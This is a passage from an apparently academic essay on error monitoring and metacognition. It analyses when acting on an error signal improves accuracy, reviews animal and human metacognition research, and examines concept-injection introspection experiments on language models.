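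Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Suppose the system revises an answer whenever the signal occurs. Let r be the chance that revising repairs a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. The share of answers that revision repairs is (1 − a) × h × r, and the share that it spoils is a × f × b. Revising pays only if the first is larger than the second, which means that

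h/f > [a/(1 − a)] × [b/r].

The left side is how many times as often the signal occurs on wrong answers as on correct ones. On the right side, a/(1 − a) is the number of correct answers for each wrong one, and b/r compares how easily revision spoils a correct answer with how easily it repairs a wrong one. If there are no false alarms, revising helps whenever it repairs any wrong answers.

In the example, h/f is 1.5 and there are four right answers for each wrong one. Suppose revising repairs half of the wrong answers it is applied to, so r is 0.5. If b is 0.1, the right side is 0.8 and revising helps, repairing 15 answers and spoiling 8. If b is 0.2, the right side is 1.6 and revising does slight harm, repairing 15 and spoiling 16. The signal is equally far above chance in both cases.

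Several recent papers on language models use almost the same quantities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives an exact formula for the error rate after correction, from which the inequality follows. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) draws attention to the effect of accuracy. When a model gets most answers right, even a small chance of spoiling them can cancel a much larger chance of repairing the others. The number of possible answers matters too. If a model replaces its answer to a four-option question with a random choice, it spoils a right answer three times in four and repairs a wrong one once in four. At 80% accuracy, this would help only if the model's signal were more than 12 times as likely to occur on an error as on a right answer.

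The effect of accuracy probably explains a result in *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about materials science. When five language models reviewed their own answers, they made 342 worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where there were fewer right answers to spoil. Telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't guarantee a gain either. On one set of questions in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but this brought no improvement because they were poor at correcting errors. Even when an oracle guided the revision, recovery rates were as low as 17%, compared with 33% for guessing again at random.

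In the chemistry paper, the bottleneck was detecting errors. Once the system had a correct reference value, it repaired 80 to 97% of the errors it flagged. But the share of errors it flagged ranged from 19 to 94% across question types, and these differences accounted for most of the variation in how much it improved.

### Gaining without discrimination

The inequality also implies that a weak reasoner can gain from revising without any sensitivity to its errors. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers right and then reconsiders all of them. If it repairs 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 60% of the right ones, it gains 160 right answers and loses 120. Because it reconsidered right and wrong answers alike, h/f is 1, which exceeds the 0.75 on the right side of the inequality.

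Something like this may have happened in an experiment in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Models critiqued and revised their answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones. Its score still rose from 13.5% to 20%, a statistically significant gain, because it started with more than six wrong answers for each right one, so even a low correction rate fixed more answers than it lost. A model with no sense of which of its answers were wrong could have done just as well, though the result doesn't show that DeepSeek V3.1 lacked one.

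This is a problem for the threshold. In the version of the 1,000-answer example where revising helped, the system repaired 15 answers and spoiled 8, for a net gain of 7. If it had ignored the signal and revised every answer, with the same chances of repair and damage, it would have repaired 100 and spoiled 80, for a net gain of 20. Revision was useful, but relying on the signal mostly limited the gain, unless each revision took so much effort that doing 1,000 of them wasn't worthwhile.

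For the signal itself to be useful, acting on it must do better than revising nothing and better than revising everything. The second condition holds when revising the unflagged answers would do more harm than good. Together the two conditions are

(1 − h)/(1 − f) < [a/(1 − a)] × [b/r] < h/f.

In the example, the middle quantity must lie between 0.94 and 1.5 for the signal to help. If b is 0.15, the quantity is 1.2, so the signal helps. Revising only the flagged answers repairs 15 and spoils 12, while revising every answer would repair 100 and spoil 120.

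There is a gap between the two limits whenever the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate, so every above-chance signal would be useful to some system with the right accuracy and skill at repair. The gap widens as the signal gets stronger.

### Whether usefulness is the right test

Critics can object that this threshold measures how useful a signal is, and that usefulness depends on things unrelated to monitoring. Suppose b is 0.15 and r is 0.5, as in the case where the signal helped. If the model's accuracy rose from 80% to 95% while nothing else changed, the required ratio would go from 1.2 to 5.7. The signal would fall far below that, so the model would no longer count as monitoring itself because its arithmetic had improved. A student who can always tell when her proof is wrong but can never fix it would also fail to meet the threshold, because her r is zero and revising never helps.

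The reliabilist can reply that we also judge other devices by the demands placed on them. Brakes that are adequate on a bicycle are useless on a lorry, even though they grip just as hard. An accurate system likewise has more right answers to protect, so it needs a more selective signal. The student can make other use of what she notices, for instance by asking a teacher or by not handing in the proof.

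Both replies have a drawback. If any use will do, almost any above-chance signal passes, because there is nearly always some possible use for it, and the stricter view becomes the permissive one. The reliabilist must therefore say which use counts. One option is to follow Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham, who judge the reliability of a process under the normal conditions for its use, and fix the accuracy, the repair skill and the purpose at their normal values for the system. Lending a student a calculator for an afternoon would then make no difference to whether she monitors herself. This may work for animals and people, whose abilities developed in fairly stable conditions. It is harder to apply to a reasoning model, which may get a primary-school sum and a research problem within the same minute.

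The calculation gives a defensible answer about when to act on an error signal, but it doesn't settle whether a signal that fails the test is poor monitoring or no monitoring. The argument for "no monitoring" still depends on treating "monitoring" as a success word. Brakes that are too weak for a lorry are still brakes, so the brake example doesn't support that treatment very well.

### Estimating reliability from a few errors

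Even if everyone agreed on a threshold, it would often be hard to tell whether a system had reached it. In the example, 1,000 answers and 200 errors give a 95% interval for h/f of about 1.0 to 2.2. That range includes ratios at which revision would do harm and others at which it would clearly help.

The uncertainty is greater when a system makes few errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote short descriptions of 45 imaginary patients and asked models whether each had probable Alzheimer-type disease or a cognitive impairment related to depression. The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. He presented each case with three differently worded prompts, and 108 of the 135 trials had a correct answer. GPT-5 was right on 94.4% of these, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.919, the highest of the models for which he could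 calculate one.

But an accuracy of 94.4% on 108 trials means only about six errors. By a standard approximation, the margin of error on that AUROC is about 0.15 either way, and one more mistake, made with more confidence than any right answer, would have lowered it to about 0.79. The trials also weren't independent, since they came from 36 patients, and the six errors could have come from as few as two patients. A newer model, GPT-5.5, made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined, although its confidence did vary with the strength of the evidence. Nazzal describes the comparison between models as exploratory and warns that the measure becomes less informative as accuracy approaches 100%.

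The older models Li tested show the same problem with hit rates. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of 500 word problems and recognized 17 of its 30 wrong solutions as wrong. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 37% to 75%, so the model may miss anywhere from a quarter to nearly two thirds of its errors. Estimating a hit rate of 15% to within five percentage points takes about 200 errors, and a system that is right 98% of the time would have to answer about 10,000 questions to make that many. More accurate systems therefore need a more selective signal before revision helps, but they make fewer errors that can be used to measure it.

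One remedy is to use harder questions, and Nazzal recommends adding more cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses. In his main run, GPT-4.1 nano made all seven of its errors on patients with moderate evidence of Alzheimer-type disease, and in five of those cases other evidence pointed to depression. On patients with this combination of evidence, the model was right 44% of the time, while its average confidence was 73%. More cases like these would produce more errors, and so a more precise estimate of how well the model monitors itself on borderline patients. But its self-monitoring could be much more or less reliable across the full range of patients.

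## The view that monitoring must carry across domains

People who think that self-monitoring must be domain-general want error signals tested on a different task, because a system can learn to react to the features of one task without registering anything about its own processing. Similarly, a child who recites her favourite picture book, turning each page at the right moment, may look as if she is reading, and giving her a different book would show whether she can.

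Every task has features that go with mistakes. In the dolphin experiment they were tones close to 2,100 Hz, and an animal that often lost its reward after such tones could learn to avoid them, as Hampton acknowledged. Within the task, this would look exactly like monitoring. But the features differ from task to task, and a tone of 2,090 Hz doesn't indicate whether a monkey remembers a picture. A learned reaction to the tones should therefore stop working in a task without them, while a system that registers how its own processing is going should still be able to tell its errors from its right answers.

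### Transfer, relearning and correlated skill

Suppose a system has learned to flag its errors in arithmetic, and researchers then give it geometry problems. If its flags distinguish wrong answers from right ones before it has had any feedback on geometry, it shows immediate transfer. This is good evidence that the flags are not a learned reaction, because the system has had no chance to learn which geometry problems to avoid.

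If the flags become informative only after practice with feedback, the system may just have learned a second set of features. Learning faster the second time wouldn't show much more, since the system would already have learned what the flag was for.

Studies of people usually measure correlated skill instead. Researchers give many people both tasks and test whether those who judge their arithmetic well also judge their geometry well. A correlation of zero wouldn't show that anyone failed to monitor either subject, because everyone might monitor both, with their skill at one unrelated to their skill at the other.

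### Rats and a model of their behaviour

Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes an experiment he and Foote published in 2007. Three rats had to press one lever after a short noise (2 to 3.62 seconds) and another after a long one (4.42 to 8 seconds). A correct press earned six food pellets and a wrong one earned nothing. On some trials a rat could decline the test beforehand for a guaranteed three pellets, while on others it had to take the test. The rats declined more often as the noises approached the middle of the range and became harder to classify. Their accuracy fell as the noises got harder, but it fell further when they had to take the test than when they had chosen to. We would expect this if the rats declined when they didn't know the answer.

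Crystal had planned to test next whether the rats would use the decline option immediately in new conditions. He lost confidence in the approach because *The Comparative Study of Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2008) presents a model that reproduces both results without assuming any metacognition. The model assigns each response a strength and selects the strongest. The strength of pressing the "short" lever is greatest for the shortest noises and falls as they get longer, while the strength of pressing the "long" lever rises. Declining has the same strength for every noise because it always earns some food.

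Suppose, using invented numbers, that a noise that seems to last d seconds gives "short" a strength of (2/d)² and "long" a strength of (d/8)², and that declining always has a strength of 0.3. The rat will decline whenever a noise seems to last between about 3.65 and 4.38 seconds, because both levers are then weaker than 0.3. Suppose also that the rat's impressions of a noise's length vary from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of half a second. It will decline about 41% of the 3.62-second noises but only 1% of the 2.5-second ones. On the 3.62-second noises it will be right 78% of the time when it has to answer and 89% of the time when it could have declined but chose to answer. On the 2.5-second noises it will almost always be right either way.

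Smith and colleagues proposed this model as an explanation without metacognition, and Crystal treats it as one, though one could argue that the model does monitor itself, since the rat declines when its own tendencies to respond are weak. If the model does work without metacognition, an animal could pass a transfer test without monitoring itself. The strength of the tendency to decline doesn't depend on the stimulus, so it needn't change when the stimuli do. Once the animal had learned which lever went with which of the new stimuli, it would decline the ones in between without further training.

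### Monkeys that changed tasks

Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, had rhesus macaques judge their answers after giving them, so the monkeys couldn't escape a hard question. In the memory task, a monkey saw six pictures one after another, then nine at once, and had to touch the one it had seen before. It then bet tokens that it could exchange for food. A high bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong, while a low bet always won one. A high bet therefore won more on average only when the chance of being right was above two thirds. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

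Monkeys that had learned to judge their answers on other tasks immediately applied the skill to a new perceptual task and a memory task. A learned aversion to particular stimuli can't easily explain this transfer. In a second experiment, the monkeys learned to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error.

A monkey could still have relied on a cue available in every task, such as how long it took to answer. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* provides some evidence against this. In that experiment, monkeys showed their confidence by how long they would wait for a reward, and their waiting times were unrelated to their reaction times unless the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. The experiment also indicated that the monkeys' metacognition was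 domain-specific. This is compatible with Kornell's result, because a monkey could bet sensibly on a new task from the start even if its skill at judging its memories were unrelated to its skill at judging what it saw.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, tried to remove the feedback that might teach animals what to avoid. They gave people and monkeys a series of different kinds of tasks. Subjects received feedback only after each block of trials, and in a rearranged order, so a monkey that got three trials right and one wrong couldn't tell which one it had got wrong. Both species still declined the hardest trials. In an earlier experiment with deferred feedback, Smith, Redford and colleagues' *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study*, the people succeeded but only one of the two monkeys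 did.

The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain results like these, though it grants that no existing method entirely excludes other explanations. Crystal is less convinced, noting that another model without metacognition, which Le Pelley built from basic principles of associative learning, reproduces the main patterns in both Couchman and colleagues' data and the rat data. He thinks researchers should build equally explicit models of metacognition and look for experiments whose results only those models predict.

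Couchman's experiment makes it unlikely that the monkeys had learned which individual stimuli to avoid, which was the original worry about the dolphin. But Crystal's objection concerns rules that don't depend on particular stimuli, and moving an animal to a new task is a poor way to detect those.

### Judging oneself in more than one domain

People can usually say how sure they are about an answer in any subject, so psychologists have concentrated on whether skill at judging one's own answers is correlated across subjects. Song, Kanai and colleagues (2011), in *Relating inter-individual differences in metacognitive performance on different perceptual tasks*, found that people who judged their own answers well on one visual task also tended to do so on another, even though performance on the two tasks was unrelated.

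The results are weaker when the tasks differ more. *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 experiments. The average correlation was 0.55 between different perceptual tasks, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.09 between perception and memory, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.21. But the samples were often small, and some of the experiments compared tasks of different formats, which can hide a real relation.

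Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, addressed both problems. They gave 181 young adults four tasks in the same two-choice format: remembering word pairs, answering general knowledge questions, judging which of two circles held more dots, and combining letters and numbers in their heads. After every answer, participants rated their confidence. Their M-ratios, which adjust for skill at the task, correlated across tasks as follows.

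| Pair of tasks | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dots and general knowledge | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.94 |
| Dots and letters-and-numbers | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.89 |
| Word pairs and letters-and-numbers | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.63 |
| Word pairs and general knowledge | 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| General knowledge and letters-and-numbers | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.65 |
| Word pairs and dots | 0.28 | −0.03 to 0.60 |

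These figures support a shared skill, but less strongly than they seem to. Each person did only 40 trials per task, so the researchers used a statistical model that estimates everyone's scores together. They had not planned this analysis. When they calculated each person's scores separately, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two remained significant. Their simulations suggest that the joint model is more accurate with so few trials, but they want to see the result replicated with more trials.

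The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that the mind has one monitor for memory and another for perception. Word pairs and general knowledge both test memory, yet the dot task correlated more closely with general knowledge than the two memory tasks did with each other. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that the shared skill may be inferring how difficult a question is. Anyone can see that two circles hold similar numbers of dots, and most people can guess which facts are obscure, but it is harder to tell which arbitrary word pairs are difficult. If they are right, part of what carries across domains is a judgment about the question rather than about one's own answer.

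Even a strong correlation need not mean that people have a single monitor. Rouault and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's M-ratios for perception and memory were correlated. Skill at judging perception was related to the volume of one brain region and skill at judging memory to the volume of another, and the two volumes were also correlated. Two separate monitors could therefore have produced what looked like a general ability. Stress or fatigue could also produce a correlation by impairing both monitors at once.

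Other evidence from the brain points to a mixture of shared and separate processes. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned people while they made matched judgments about perception and memory. Activity in the anterior prefrontal cortex predicted confidence differently in each domain, while activity in a network along the brain's midline predicted it in both. Rouault and colleagues also report that patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex answered questions about dots and remembered words as well as healthy people did. The patients were worse at judging their answers about dots, but not at judging their memory for words.

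### Language models across subjects and tasks

How well language models' confidence tracks their correctness also varies by subject. Cacioli measured the share of the uncertainty about correctness that a confidence signal removes, and for all four models he tested, it was lowest in science and technology. For Gemma 2 it was 8% in that subject, compared with 28% in popular culture and entertainment. For the basic version of Llama 3 it ranged only from 26% to 33% across subjects. All the questions were trivia, so moving between subjects was a much smaller change than moving from dots to words.

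Servajean and Servajean compared models on three judgements about sentences: whether one was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". GPT-5's M-ratio was higher than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's by 0.16 on the first and 0.21 on the second, but the difference on the third was too uncertain to call meaningful. Servajean and Servajean warn that when efficiency varies this much, results from one task may not generalize to others. Every model's confidence was informative on all three tasks without special training, which resembles immediate transfer. But the models had learned from enormous amounts of text, and we don't know which kinds of judgement were new to them.

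Park and colleagues came closer to the design of the monkey experiments, because they trained models on one set of questions and tested them on others. They made many slightly altered copies of a model and asked each copy a factual question and, separately, whether it knew the answer. If a copy said it knew, it scored two points for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If it said it didn't know, it scored one point whether its answer was right or wrong, so it could gain nothing by giving wrong answers on purpose. They then shifted the model towards the copies with the highest scores and repeated the process.

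After Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on English trivia, its type 2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy stayed at about 42%. Gemma 3 4B's type 2 d′ rose from 0.04, almost chance, to 0.92. Park and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other sets of questions and to other languages without further training. They also taught a model invented facts before training it on trivia. They found that the trivia training improved its judgments about which of the invented facts it knew, although it had never practised judging them.

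The invented facts are the most persuasive evidence, because a model couldn't have learned from earlier text which of them tend to be hard. The transfer is still fairly narrow, since all of these tests involve recalling facts. A model that does well on them might be unable to tell that it had made a mistake halfway through a calculation.

### What the requirement would exclude

If monitoring required one mechanism that served every domain, people might not monitor themselves either, or might do so only through the shared part of the process. The patients with prefrontal damage are a clear case against this requirement. They judged their own memory as well as anyone, and it would be strange to say they had stopped monitoring it because they had become worse at judging dots.

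A weaker version requires only some sensitivity to error in each domain, whatever produces it. Most people would probably meet this requirement, but so would a system with two unrelated sets of learned reactions, and the original requirement was meant to exclude such a system.

It is also unclear what counts as a domain. Rouault and colleagues raise the possibility that domains lie along a continuum, without sharp boundaries. A signal that works for both multiplication and division crosses a boundary if the two are separate domains, but not if arithmetic is a single domain. Reliabilists had much the same difficulty in choosing the relevant kind of process.

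### Generality as evidence

Someone could accept all this and still think transfer tests are worth doing. A child who can read a second book has shown that she hadn't merely memorized the first. But if she can't read a book in Greek, we don't conclude that she can't read English. Similarly, transfer can be evidence that a system monitors itself without being part of what monitoring is.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that reading seems to require some generality. A child who could manage only sentences she had seen before would not be reading. Likewise, an error signal that worked only for a fixed list of sums would be a memory of those sums, not a way of monitoring arithmetic. This is a good point, but it supports only a much weaker requirement, that the signal should work on new problems of the same kind.

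Transfer is limited evidence of monitoring, because an animal may succeed or fail at it for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes a capuchin monkey that had solved a puzzle containing a trap but failed when experimenters rotated the trap by 180 degrees. Rhesus monkeys, however, learned to choose the smaller of two amounts of food in order to receive the larger, and transferred this rule from the quantity of food to its quality. Neither case involved the monkeys judging their own errors, so whether a skill transfers may depend mainly on how abstractly the animal has learned it.

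A crude rule can transfer for the same reason. Suppose a system gives its longest answers low confidence. If long answers are more often wrong in arithmetic, geometry and history, the rule will help distinguish errors from correct answers in all three with no new learning. It would work just as well on somebody else's answers, which suggests that it has little to do with monitoring oneself.

A rough calculation shows the limits of transfer as evidence of monitoring. Suppose we initially think a system is equally likely to be monitoring itself, reacting to features of one task, or following a crude rule that works everywhere. Suppose also that immediate transfer has an 80% chance if the system is monitoring itself or following the crude rule, but only a 10% chance if it is reacting to one task's features. After a successful transfer, the probability of the one-task explanation falls from 33%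 to 6%, and the other two rise to 47% each. Further successes would make the one-task explanation even less likely, but would never favour monitoring over the crude rule.

A defender could add a domain in which long answers are more often right, such as questions that ask for every member of a list, where short answers tend to be incomplete. The rule about length would then fail, while a real monitor should still work. But the new domain exposes the rule by breaking the link between length and error, and researchers can break that link within arithmetic. They could have the system write out half of its sums in full and half briefly, regardless of difficulty, and see whether its flags followed the length or the mistakes.

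## The view that the signal must depend on the error itself

Some people hold that a system monitors itself only if its error signal depends on the error itself. For them, a "wait" after 17 × 6 = 112 counts only if the model would have been less likely to write it after 102, with all else the same. If researchers vary the length and correctness of a system's answers separately and find that its flags follow length, the system has not been registering its errors, however many of them it flagged.

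This requirement fits how we ordinarily talk about noticing. Someone who looks over a friend's homework and doubts every long sum will often be right, but he hasn't noticed any mistakes, because he would have doubted the same sums if the answers had been correct. The requirement also excludes the commas and the rule about long answers without needing a minimum size or a second domain.

### Tracking and causal dependence

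The view has a close relative in the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, presents a theory from 1981 on which a true belief that p is knowledge only if it meets two further conditions:

- if p were not true, the person would not believe it;
- if p were true, the person would believe it.

A belief that meets both conditions "tracks" the truth. Becker and Black find the same idea in earlier work by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman, and describe it as a capacity to discriminate. If p is "this step is wrong" and we replace the belief with an error signal, the conditions become:

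- if the step were right, the signal would not occur;
- if the step were wrong, the signal would occur.

The last condition covers slightly different circumstances as well as the actual ones, so it isn't redundant even when the step is wrong and the signal has occurred. Nozick imagines a man floating in a tank while psychologists stimulate his brain to make him believe that he is in a tank. If he weren't in the tank, he wouldn't believe it. But they could as easily have given him some other belief, so he might have been in the tank without believing it. He therefore doesn't know that he is there. Similarly, a model fails this condition if it wrote "wait" after an error but would have missed the same error had it worded the line a little differently.

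David Lewis's theory of causation uses almost the same pair of conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one event causally depends on another if the first would occur if the second did, and would not occur if the second did not. When both events have happened, Lewis counts the first condition as automatically true. Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, points out that Nozick requires something slightly stronger, a causal relation stable enough to survive small changes in circumstances. Nozick's version therefore includes some reliability, while Lewis's requires only that this particular "wait" depended on this particular error.

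Language models choose their words partly at random, so an error may only make a "wait" more likely. Lewis allows for chance by saying that an event depends on a cause if, without the cause, its chance would have been much less. Over many steps, the corresponding requirement is

P(signal | step made wrong) > P(signal | step made right).

The permissive view compares steps that happened to be wrong with steps that happened to be right, and these may differ in many other ways. This inequality compares the same steps under two conditions, so a signal that only accompanies errors doesn't satisfy it.

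### When the error and the signal share a cause

A hard problem may make both a mistake and a "wait" more likely, so the two may be correlated even if the errors do nothing to produce the word. To work out what would have happened without an event, Lewis holds the past fixed until about the time of the event. The problem was already hard before the model wrote the step, so if the step had been right, the problem would still have been hard and the "wait" just as likely. Lewis doesn't allow backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that if the step had been right, the problem would have been easier, and so there would have been no "wait".

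Lewis's rule also excludes some signals that look like good self-monitoring. Suppose the model loses track of a carried digit, which causes both the wrong product and the "wait". If it had written the correct product, 102, by luck, it would still have lost track of the digit and still have written "wait". By Lewis's rule, the signal therefore depends on losing track of the digit but not on the error. Yet a student who doubts her answer because she felt her attention slip is surely registering how her own processing is going.

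Barrington shows that Nozick cannot adopt the rule of holding the past fixed either. Suppose someone sees lightning nearby and concludes that she is about to hear thunder. If we hold the past fixed and remove only the thunder, she still sees the lightning and expects thunder, so her belief doesn't track the truth. To count it as knowledge, Nozick must let the past vary, so that without thunder there would have been no lightning. But if we let the past vary freely for error signals, then had the system answered correctly, the problem might have been easier, and a signal triggered by difficulty could pass the test for depending on the error itself.

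What "the same but right" means therefore depends on what we hold fixed:

| Held fixed | Allowed to vary | What a signal that passes may register |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before the step | Whether the step is right | The error |
| The problem | How the system works on it | The error, or something in the processing that led to it |
| Only the kind of task | The problem and the processing | The error, the processing, or the problem's difficulty |

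"All else the same" most naturally means that everything before the step is held fixed. But a muddle is part of the system's own processing, so a signal that responds to it may still be self-monitoring. This gives good reason to hold the problem fixed, because its difficulty isn't a fact about the system's processing, but much less reason to hold the processing fixed too.

### Planting errors and comparing attempts

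Researchers can test whether the signal depends on the error by editing the model's trace. They might change a correct 102 to 112 and see whether a "wait" follows, or change a wrong 112 to 102 and see whether the "wait" disappears. Everything before the edited step stays the same, so the problem's difficulty can't explain a difference.

But the model might never have written the planted 112 itself, so a "wait" could be a reaction to an unexpected number, whether right or wrong. One control is to insert a step that is equally unexpected but correct, such as 17 × 6 = 204/2. A planted error also lacks the confused reasoning that usually comes before a real one, so a model that ignored planted errors might still notice its own. A model might also catch planted errors by checking the text as it would check anyone's.

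The alternative is a within-problem comparison, in which the model attempts one problem many times. Its choice of words is partly random, so some attempts go wrong and others don't. Suppose that in 100 attempts it gets the first multiplication wrong 50 times, and that it writes "wait" after 20 of the 50 wrong products (40%) and 5 of the 50 right ones (10%). The problem's difficulty can't explain this difference, because the problem was the same every time.

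Researchers need to mark the step as it stood before the signal. Suppose the model then corrects 15 of the 20 errors it flagged and spoils none of the right products. If researchers sorted the attempts by final answer, they would find a "wait" in 20 of the 65 right ones (31%) and 5 of the 35 wrong ones (14%). The signal would seem to be associated with right answers, because each successful correction moves a flagged error into the right group.

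Within-problem comparisons use only mistakes that the model makes by itself, but they don't control for other differences between attempts. For example, the model may have chosen a longer method in some attempts, which made both a mistake and a "wait" more likely. Researchers can reduce this effect by comparing attempts that used the same method. The comparison also requires problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it can't show whether a model would notice a mistake it makes every time.

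Planting an error tests whether the signal depends on the error itself. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem also detects a signal that depends on confused processing. If a signal appears after natural errors but not after planted ones, it may well depend on the processing that led to the error.

### Injecting a thought

Researchers who study introspection in language models have made dependence one of their standards. Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, sets four criteria in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* for a model's description of its internal state:

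- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: it causally depends on the state, so that if the state were different, the description would change accordingly.
- Internality: the influence of the state on the description doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers that it is in the state, instead of simply putting the state into words.

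Grounding is the dependence requirement applied to internal states. The lightweight account in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* also requires accuracy and a causal link. But a model that infers its temperature setting by reading its own text doesn't meet the internality criterion.

Requiring the signal to be internal may be too strict for error monitoring. A model that rereads "17 × 6 = 112" and sees that it is wrong has caught its own mistake, as a person does when she checks her written work. Someone who requires only that the signal depend on the error can count both as self-monitoring.

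Lindsey tested grounding by changing a model's internal state directly. He recorded the model's activations, the numbers that represent what it is processing, just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread". He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing bread. He told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its network, asked whether it detected one, and on some trials added such a pattern to its activations while it answered. He counted an answer as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

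Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and point in the network. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The signal therefore had very high precision but a low hit rate.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. Injecting the same patterns didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The model might have claimed to detect a thought only because this let it talk about the concept, so he also invited it to discuss any concept if it had detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%. Random patterns needed to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

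In one run with "amphitheaters" injected, the model denied detecting anything, then wrote the word where it made no sense. It continued "wait, that's odd" and reported the injected thought. This resembles a revision in a reasoning trace. The report depended on the injection, but it didn't count as a success because the model could have inferred the thought from its own text.

An injected thought isn't an error, so these trials only show dependence on an internal disturbance. Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to error monitoring. He asked a model for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word. Injecting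 the pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect.

The model's judgment therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on whether the word suited the sentence. But the injection also made the model accept a word it had not chosen. The signal seems to detect a mismatch between what the model was about to write and what appeared. It would catch a slip in carrying out a plan but miss a mistake in the plan itself, such as wrongly calculating 112 and then writing 112, because the output would match the plan.

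### Detecting that something is wrong, but not what

A signal could depend on an error without indicating what the error is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found this pattern when they repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 54% of coherent responses when the injection was made at the best point in its network, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any point. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injected thought when there was no injection, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama 3.1 405B.

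This is enough for an error signal. A model that registered only that something had gone wrong in the last few lines would have a reason to recheck them. But Lederman and Mahowald's other questions make the result less impressive. For many injection points in the network, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself. At one point where this didn't happen, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, but only at some points in the network.

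*Introspection or entropy?* proposes that such results can be explained without introspection, because an injection makes a model less certain about everything. Normally the model is very likely to answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injected thought or whether the Earth is flat. An injection makes it less certain of both answers, so "yes" becomes more likely. Across 14 open models, the average shift towards "yes" was about the same for both kinds of question, although some models shifted much more on one kind than the other. The models were also no more likely to report a thought about oceans when the injected thought was about oceans than when it was about something unrelated, such as masquerades.

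On this account, Lindsey's check with unrelated questions could have missed the effect. Suppose an injection raises the log-odds of "yes" by 4. If they start at −10, the chance of "yes" rises only from 0.005% to 0.25%, too little to notice. If they start at −2, it rises from 12% to 88%. The same shift could therefore change the answer to the question about thoughts without visibly affecting the answer to the question about the Earth.

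The objection is strongest against counting a correctly named concept as evidence. If the injection continues while the model writes, it makes the concept's name more likely whether or not the model has detected anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, correct naming dropped dramatically, but detection changed much less. A commenter on *Introspection or entropy?* says that leaving the injection on creates much of the uncertainty the post describes, and reports that models could still identify concepts in experiments where the injection was off while they answered.

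Greater uncertainty can't easily explain results from a task with more than two answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models saw ten labelled words and had to say at which one, if any, the experimenters had injected a concept. The text was the same in every version, and only the first word of the answer counted. Three small open models chose the right position on 44 to 66% of injection trials, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among the ten. A general shift towards "yes" might lead a model to report some position, but it wouldn't help the model choose the right one.

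On trials without an injection, two of the models correctly answered "none" almost 90% of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the words. Llama 3.1 8B did so only 63% of the time, and with one labelling it wrongly reported a position on 87% of these trials. Zou and colleagues also selected the concepts that each model located best, so the success rates would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

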